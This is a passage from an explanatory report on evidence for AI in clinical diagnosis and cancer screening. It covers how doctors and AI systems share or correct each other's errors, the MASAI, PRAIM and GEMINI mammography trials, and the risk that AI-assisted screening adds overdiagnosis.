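A system can name the right disease and still give bad advice. In the Polish study, reviewers rated the plan for tests or treatment less than good in 23 of the cases that Doctorina diagnosed correctly. The NOHARM study by Wu and colleagues focused on such advice, using primary care doctors' questions to specialists.

Twenty-nine physicians, most of them specialists, set the reference standard. They rated how much good or harm each of 4,249 possible actions would do, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. A doctor who checks an AI's answer only for bad suggestions would miss most of the severe errors.

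Medical tools that look up published sources made fewer harmful errors than general-purpose models. This conflicts with the earlier comparison, in which general-purpose models beat specialist ones. The two studies used different tasks, so which kind of system is better may depend on whether a doctor wants a diagnosis or a complete plan.

### Doctors working with AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians from across the United States, each of whom wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use conventional references but no AI, for two they could also chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. Each doctor served as their own comparison, and the researchers varied the order.

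They scored each plan on precision, the share of its recommendations that were appropriate, and recall, the share of the appropriate actions that it included. Errors with more serious consequences counted for more. The final score combines the two:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A long list of every conceivable test would have high recall but low precision, so this score doesn't simply reward length.

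Doctors scored higher with access to AI than without it. Some doctors with access ignored the AI, and the gap between doctors who used it and those who didn't was larger. This second comparison is less reliable because doctors chose whether to use the AI, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

The human baseline here is generalists who could use their normal references but could not consult a specialist. This is close to the care a patient gets while waiting for a specialist's reply, so it is one of the more realistic baselines in this research. But the doctors worked from written cases, and the score measures the quality of their plans rather than how often they misdiagnosed patients.

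Doctors with AI help did worse than the leading models partly because they left out good recommendations the AI had given them. They also recommended appropriate actions that the AI had missed, and Wu and colleagues calculated that adding the suggestions they had left out to their plans would have produced better results than either the doctors or the AI achieved. These findings support Emanuel and colleagues' claim that a doctor can make an AI's work worse, but they contradict the idea that the doctor has nothing to add.

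An older randomised trial of diagnosis had a similar result. According to a summary by Nkansah and colleagues, Ethan Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that access to a language model didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional references, although the model did well alone. Goh was also a senior author of the NOHARM study, in which AI did help. The change could be due to better models, the larger number of doctors, or the switch from diagnosis to treatment plans.

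Results from working clinics are also mixed. In the Kenyan trial that Sumant Ranji cites, better written diagnoses didn't lead to fewer treatment failures. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which an AI tool helped nurses identify patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Triage sets the order in which patients are seen, so this doesn't show that diagnoses became more accurate.

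Doctors also have to keep using an AI system for it to help. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a prospective trial in which emergency doctors consulted an accurate AI system less as their shifts went on. If tired doctors make more mistakes, they may be consulting the system less when they need it most. A test in which every doctor reads every AI answer would overestimate the benefit in practice.

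### How doctors and AI influence each other

A second opinion is most useful when it is formed independently of the first. In the AMIE study, clinicians returned 44 surveys about patients whose AI transcript or summary they had been able to review. In 57% of these, they said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. They usually found it helpful and called it somewhat harmful only once. But clinicians can't easily tell when a suggestion has misled them, and some of the supervising doctors warned that AMIE's list could lead a clinician to focus on the wrong disease.

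Wu and colleagues warn that a more accurate system can make this worse, because doctors who have seen it succeed many times have less reason to check it. Their own results mostly show the opposite problem, with doctors leaving out good advice. Both can happen in the same hospital, and a doctor who simply trusted the AI more would leave out less good advice but accept more bad advice. Doctors need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong. Its confidence may not be a useful guide, since Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right.

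Doctors can also mislead an AI system. If a doctor suspects a stomach infection and records only the symptoms that fit, the chart the system reads may omit that the patient was dizzy. The tests a doctor orders also reveal what the doctor suspects.

A hospital could reduce this influence by asking doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, and by letting the AI question the patient directly. Neither step would make the two opinions fully independent, because an unusual illness can mislead both the doctor and the AI.

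### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each miss a disease in 10% of the patients who have it. If their errors are independent, the AI is no more likely to miss a patient whom the doctor missed than any other patient, and they both miss 10% × 10%, or 1%. If some patients are hard for both of them, the overlap is larger. With the same miss rate *p* for each and a correlation *r* between their errors, it is:

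- Share missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that the doctor and the AI make independent errors, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same patients. If each misses 10% of patients and the correlation is 0.5, both miss the same 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, of patients.

| Patients with the disease | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss it | 1% | 5.5% |
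| Only the doctor misses it | 9% | 4.5% |
| Only the AI misses it | 9% | 4.5% |
| Both find it | 81% | 85.5% |
| Chance that the AI misses a case the doctor missed | 10% | 55% |

If the hospital follows up every patient whom the doctor or the AI flags, it misses 1% of cases in the first column and 5.5% in the second. The AI is equally accurate in both columns, but adding it prevents nine in ten of the doctor's misses in the first and fewer than half in the second. The hospital also has to follow up the false alarms of both the doctor and the AI.

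In the hypothetical audit by Amoei and colleagues, the doctor and the AI were both wrong in 1.5% of cases, which implies a correlation of about 0.1 between their errors. If the correlation were 0.5, both would be wrong in about 4.6% of cases. Even a team that always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would still get those cases wrong.

### Measured overlap

The Polish study gives some idea of how large the overlap is. All five AI systems chose the wrong first diagnosis in eight of the 150 cases. If their errors were independent, we would expect about 0.15 such cases, given their individual error rates.

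The published counts also allow a calculation for pairs of systems. "Wrong" here includes a few runs that failed for technical reasons.

| Pair | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina and Kimi K3 | 15 cases | 5.8 | 0.39 |
| Doctorina and Claude Opus 5 | 16 cases | 7.0 | 0.36 |
| Doctorina, two separate runs | 17 cases | 5.2 | 0.52 |

A correlation of 0.5 is therefore roughly what one product showed when compared with itself. Systems from different companies overlapped less, but still shared more than twice as many errors as expected by chance. A hospital that buys a second AI system to check the first can expect it to catch some errors and repeat many others.

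Nkansah and colleagues compared doctors' errors with the AI systems' errors only on the eight cases that all five systems got wrong. In seven of them, every doctor who had attempted the case was wrong too. Each case had one or two doctors, and their average error rate was 43%, so if their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, doctors would be expected to all be wrong in at most three or four of the eight cases. Eight cases are too few to calculate a reliable correlation, and shared errors are most likely in cases that every system got wrong.

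Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, since a case may have had a questionable reference diagnosis or left out a fact needed to reach it. In a real clinic, a doctor might have solved the same cases by examining the patient or waiting a few days. The doctors and AI systems may also have been wrong in different ways. If a patient has a blood clot in the lung, and a doctor says pneumonia while an AI system says heart failure, their disagreement can still prompt another test, whereas there would be no such warning if both said pneumonia.

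## AI in cancer screening and the risk of more overdiagnosis

Researchers have compared AI with ordinary practice most thoroughly in breast screening, because they can divide the women who attend between AI-supported and normal reading. In the first randomised trial, AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with almost no extra false alarms. Some of the extra cancers were probably dangerous tumours found early, while others might never have caused trouble. After two years of follow-up, researchers still don't know how many belong to each group.

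### The Swedish MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women attending screening at four sites in south-west Sweden to have their mammograms read with or without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Europe. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

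The radiologists could see the score from the start. For mammograms scoring 8 or more, they could also display marks over suspicious areas after finishing their own reading. The researchers told them to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The radiologists often overruled the system, recalling only 39% of these women.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
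|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate was 1.29 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), and radiologists did 44% less reading. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers and raised only seven more false alarms, whereas the second reader in the Dutch study of double reading added about six and a half false alarms for each extra cancer. If radiologists had only lowered their threshold for recall, they would have raised many more false alarms, so AI seems to have made the reading more accurate.

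The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% only just meets that standard. The 12% reduction often described in news reports could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues say the trial was too small to show superiority (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

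In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez praises the trial but points out that it tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and that the radiologists were fairly experienced. Swedish radiologists also recall very few women. The results may not carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and recall rates are several times as high.

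### PRAIM and the British studies

The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose whether to use software containing an AI system called Vara. A woman was counted in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used it.

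Vara labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal". If the radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% clear, Vara displayed an alert showing where to look again.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were nearly the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The adjustment changed the results considerably because some radiologists preferred to use the AI software for mammograms it had already labelled normal and their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was only about 8% higher, and its recall rate was also higher (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways and got similar answers, but the study is still weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

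The alerts show more directly what AI added. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that Vara had labelled normal.

A Scottish study called GEMINI avoided this uncertainty by using AI only after ordinary reading was complete. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. Ordinary reading found 106 cancers. The AI system flagged another 1,345 women whom radiologists hadn't recalled. After a further review, radiologists recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. This increased detection by 10%, with four false alarms per extra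 cancer.

The gain varies with the system and how radiologists use it. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study that de Vries and colleagues cite, one radiologist with AI found only 4% more cancers than two radiologists.

Randomised trials in the United States and Britain have not yet reported results. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*, the American PRISM trial will use the same AI system as MASAI and is intended to cover about 400,000 mammograms. England's EDITH trial began in November 2026 and is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

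### Why finding more cancers is ambiguous

Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in MASAI's AI group and 355 in the control group, counting both screening and interval cancers. Some of the 65 extra diagnoses may be due to chance. The rest are either cancers that would have been diagnosed later without AI or overdiagnosed ones.

The same uncertainty affects sensitivity, which rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. If all 76 extra cancers found by screening had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% (338 ÷ 431). About two-thirds of the reported gain would have appeared even if AI had not benefited any patients.

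It's very unlikely that all 76 extra cancers were harmless. If 15% were, as Ryser and colleagues estimate for American women screened every two years, AI would add about 0.2 overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women screened. If half were, it would add 0.7. The harmless share could well be higher among the extra cancers than among those radiologists find unaided, since a more sensitive test tends to find tumours that are further from causing symptoms.

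### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is usually found because it causes symptoms, so catching one earlier through screening is good evidence that it wasn't overdiagnosed. MASAI's AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers and 76 more screen-detected cancers than the control group. At face value, about one in seven of the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years. Allowing for chance, the true share could be from none to about half.

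The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Of these, 38 were large (over 20 mm or locally advanced), compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 were of the more aggressive molecular types, compared with 59. These differences are encouraging but, like the total, are based on small numbers.

Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers, because many can't be seen on the earlier mammogram. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 119 cases in Switzerland, and radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 31%. If the same share applied to MASAI's control group, about 29 of its 93 interval cancers would have been visible. Preventing all 29 would explain fewer than half of the 76 extra cancers.

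Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested AI on old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. The women's later diagnoses were already known. When AI replaced the second radiologist, it or the remaining radiologist flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screens, compared with 15% flagged by two radiologists.

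Most of this advantage disappeared at arbitration, when two readers decide whether to recall the woman. The final figures were 8.8% with AI (about 12 of 136 cancers) and 5.9% without (about eight). Matias and Shetty write in *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* that Google's system identified 25% of the interval cancers, but under the study's rules few of those women would have had an earlier diagnosis. The arbitrators often had good reason to overrule the system. It had marked the wrong part of the breast in 36 of the 84 cancers that it flagged and they dismissed.

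The clearest evidence that AI can pick out women with dangerous cancers comes from the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which radiologists followed up AI warnings with a better scan. The trial randomly assigned 1,315 women to have an MRI scan or not. Their mammograms had looked clear, but their AI risk scores were in the top 7%. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that after 27 months, the combined rate of interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 mm and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly three women compared with 17.

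Overdiagnosis can't explain that difference, because all of the women counted had cancers that had surfaced, grown or spread. But some of the cancers found by MRI may have been harmless. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, an earlier paper on the trial, reports 64 cancers detected per 1,000 MRI scans. That is about three times the 21 late diagnoses per 1,000 women that the scans prevented. Ordinary screening would have found some of the remaining cancers while they were still small, and some might never have caused harm. The trial shows the benefit of MRI for women selected by AI, not the benefit of using AI to read mammograms.

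### In situ and low-grade cancers

Tumour type gives earlier but less certain evidence of overdiagnosis. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), especially when low-grade, is more likely to be harmless than an invasive cancer, and low-grade invasive cancers usually grow more slowly than high-grade ones.

| | MASAI | PRAIM | GEMINI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers found by screening | +29% | +18% | +10% |
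| In situ cancers | +51% | +68% | 4 of the 11 extra cancers |
| Invasive cancers | +24% | +8% (could be chance) | 7 of the 11 |
| Low-grade invasive cancers | +49% | +30% | None |
| High-grade invasive cancers | +20% (could be chance) | −29% | 1 of the 11 |

Concern about overdiagnosis began with MASAI's interim results, in which about half of the extra cancers were in situ. Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti, two Italian screening researchers quoted by Springer Medicine, wrote that it was important to find out whether these were overdiagnosed. In the full trial, a smaller share of the extra cancers was in situ, with 53 extra invasive cancers and 23 extra in situ ones.

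Hernström and colleagues stress that AI did not increase detection of low-grade DCIS, and that about half of the extra DCIS was high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive. They accept that the nine extra intermediate-grade cases could add to overdiagnosis. But each group had only three cases of low-grade DCIS, too few to show reliably whether AI affects how often it is detected.

AI-supported reading found 53 more invasive cancers than reading without AI. Low-grade cancers, which usually grow slowly, accounted for 33 of the increase (100 compared with 67). Triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, accounted for 10 (16 compared with six).

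Most of the extra cancers that AI-supported screening found in the MASAI trial were small, invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. An expert panel concluded that this suggests a real benefit "rather than overdiagnosis" (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*). This reasoning is weak because most overdiagnosed cancers share these features with dangerous cancers found early: they are small and haven't spread.

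PRAIM gives more cause for concern. Screening found DCIS in 1.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without, a difference that accounts for more than half of the extra cancers. The combined rate of intermediate- and high-grade invasive cancers barely changed, at about 3.7 per 1,000 with AI and 3.6 without. Eisemann and colleagues say the increase in DCIS raises concerns about overdiagnosis and that only follow-up can show how much of it was useful. They still call for "urgent efforts" to bring AI into screening guidelines. Their team included employees of the company that makes Vara.

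The fall in high-grade cancers in PRAIM may have occurred because radiologists using AI missed some, or because the adjustment didn't make the two groups fully comparable. Chance could also have contributed, as could missing records, since the tumour's grade was unrecorded more often in the AI group. The fall doesn't show that AI prevented any cancers, because the tumours were already there on the day of the mammogram.

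In GEMINI, three of the four extra in situ cancers were high-grade and one was intermediate-grade, and six of the seven invasive cancers were intermediate-grade. That mix is reassuring, but 11 cancers are too few to outweigh the evidence from the hundreds in PRAIM.

### Later screening rounds and deaths

If AI finds dangerous cancers early, women whose mammograms were read with AI should have fewer cancers at their next screen than the control group, and especially fewer advanced ones. The gap between the two groups in total cancers found should also start to narrow. This test works only if radiologists read the control group's next mammograms without AI, since otherwise AI would find harmless cancers in both groups.

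MASAI's published results stop before this point, but they include an early sign of a possible benefit. The AI group had 82 large tumours over the two years, counting both screening and interval cancers, and the control group had 96. This difference would be worthwhile if it were real, but it could easily have arisen by chance. PRAIM and GEMINI have not yet reported even interval cancers.

Researchers can't expect to measure an effect on deaths in a trial of MASAI's size. UK screening reaches about 2.1 million women a year and helps prevent about 1,300 deaths, according to the Xinhua report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026). At that rate, screening the 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group once would prevent about 33 deaths. If AI increased the benefit by a tenth, it would prevent three more, too few to distinguish from chance. Even if half of the women in EDITH had AI-supported reading, the same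 improvement would prevent only about 22 more deaths.

Advanced cancers at later screens are therefore the best measure researchers can realistically hope for in the next few years. Based on the evidence so far, AI probably finds some dangerous breast cancers earlier. It probably also adds some overdiagnosis, and PRAIM suggests that the amount may depend on the system and how radiologists use it.

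### Small polyps in colonoscopy

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that colonoscopy is the other kind of screening in which researchers have tested AI in randomised trials. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel, and the AI system draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Doctors remove polyps called adenomas because a few of them turn into cancer over many years.

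Cesare Hassan and colleagues pooled 21 randomised trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy in 2023. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44% of patients with AI and 36% without it. Nearly all the extra adenomas were small. Detection of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not clearly increase, and doctors using AI removed more polyps that had no potential to become cancer.

Removing a small polyp does much less harm than treating a harmless breast cancer, but patients with adenomas may then need more frequent colonoscopies. Models predict that for every 10,000 people screened with AI, there would be about 11 fewer bowel cancers and two fewer deaths over ten years, while about 635 more people would need closer monitoring, or nearly 60 for each cancer prevented.

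Three expert panels considered much the same evidence in 2025 and reached different conclusions about the routine use of AI in colonoscopy. A panel convened by the *BMJ* advised against it, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy cautiously favoured it. All three considered the benefits and harms closely balanced. They disagreed mainly about whether a small and uncertain reduction in cancer justifies the extra colonoscopies.

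### Prostate MRI

Researchers testing AI on prostate MRI scans have done more to avoid rewarding overdiagnosis. In the PI-CAI study, which Anindo Saha and colleagues published in 2024, an AI system got credit only for finding "clinically significant" cancer, meaning intermediate grade or higher. Flagging a man who had only low-grade cancer counted as a false positive.

The AI system outperformed a group of 62 radiologists on 400 scans. When set to find as many significant cancers as the radiologists did, it produced half as many false positives and flagged 20% fewer men with low-grade cancer. But Saha's team found that the AI did no better than the readings radiologists had made in ordinary practice, when they had more information about the patient. At the same sensitivity, both had a specificity of about 69%.

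MASAI's increase in cancer detection is smaller on a similar measure, which leaves out low-grade invasive cancers and all in situ cancers except high-grade DCIS. AI-supported reading found 195 of the remaining cancers, compared with 167 in the control group. That is an increase of about 16% (confidence interval from a 5% decrease to a 43% increase), whereas the increase for all cancers was 29%. This measure is too strict in one respect, because a low-grade breast cancer can eventually kill a woman who is young enough, but it shows how much of the 29% increase depends on counting every cancer equally.

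Scoring only significant cancers reduces the problem without removing it, because older men can still be overdiagnosed with intermediate-grade ones.

### Training labels

Training labels affect what a system learns to find. Eisemann and colleagues explain that Vara's developers trained it on more than two million images. They labelled each image normal, benign or malignant using radiologists' reports, marked-up findings and biopsies, and used later screens to confirm the normal ones. Harmless and deadly cancers both count as "malignant", so these labels don't train the system to score them differently.

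Suppose two women's mammograms each suggest a 10% chance of cancer. If the first woman has cancer, it is probably dangerous, while if the second has cancer, it is probably harmless. Suppose also that a false alarm does one unit of harm, an overdiagnosed cancer does ten units of harm, and finding a dangerous cancer does 50 units of good.

| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous cancer | 8% | 2% |
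| Chance of a harmless cancer | 2% | 8% |
| Chance of no cancer | 90% | 90% |
| Expected benefit of recall | 8% × 50 = 4.0 | 2% × 50 = 1.0 |
| Expected harm of recall | 2% × 10 + 90% × 1 = 1.1 | 8% × 10 + 90% × 1 = 1.7 |

On balance, recall helps the first woman and harms the second, but a system trained perfectly on biopsy results would still give both a score of 10%.

It is less clear that biopsy labels have made overdiagnosis worse in practice. We would expect the increase in DCIS in PRAIM if they had, but AI may simply be good at spotting the tiny specks of calcium that often reveal DCIS. Radiologists also learn from biopsy results, so their judgement may have the same bias. Researchers could test this by training the same system once on biopsy results and once on labels that separate dangerous cancers from harmless ones, then comparing what each version finds.

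Such labels are hard to get, because doctors treat nearly every cancer they find. The trials in which doctors monitor DCIS without operating can supply some, but they include only hundreds of women, and a system like Vara needs far more examples.

Interval cancers, which cause symptoms after a clear mammogram, are a more plentiful source of training data. Developers can label the last clear mammogram as one that should have prompted a recall. This would teach a system to look for cancers that go on to cause symptoms, but not to ignore harmless ones. For that, developers would need mammograms showing tumours that stayed unchanged for many years without treatment. Those are rare, and by the time anyone could be sure of the outcome, the images would come from outdated machines.

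Overdiagnosis depends on the patient as well as the tumour, so a system trained on outcomes would also need data on each woman's age and health. Labelling cancers by grade, as in PI-CAI, is a cruder substitute, but developers could do it now using existing pathology reports.
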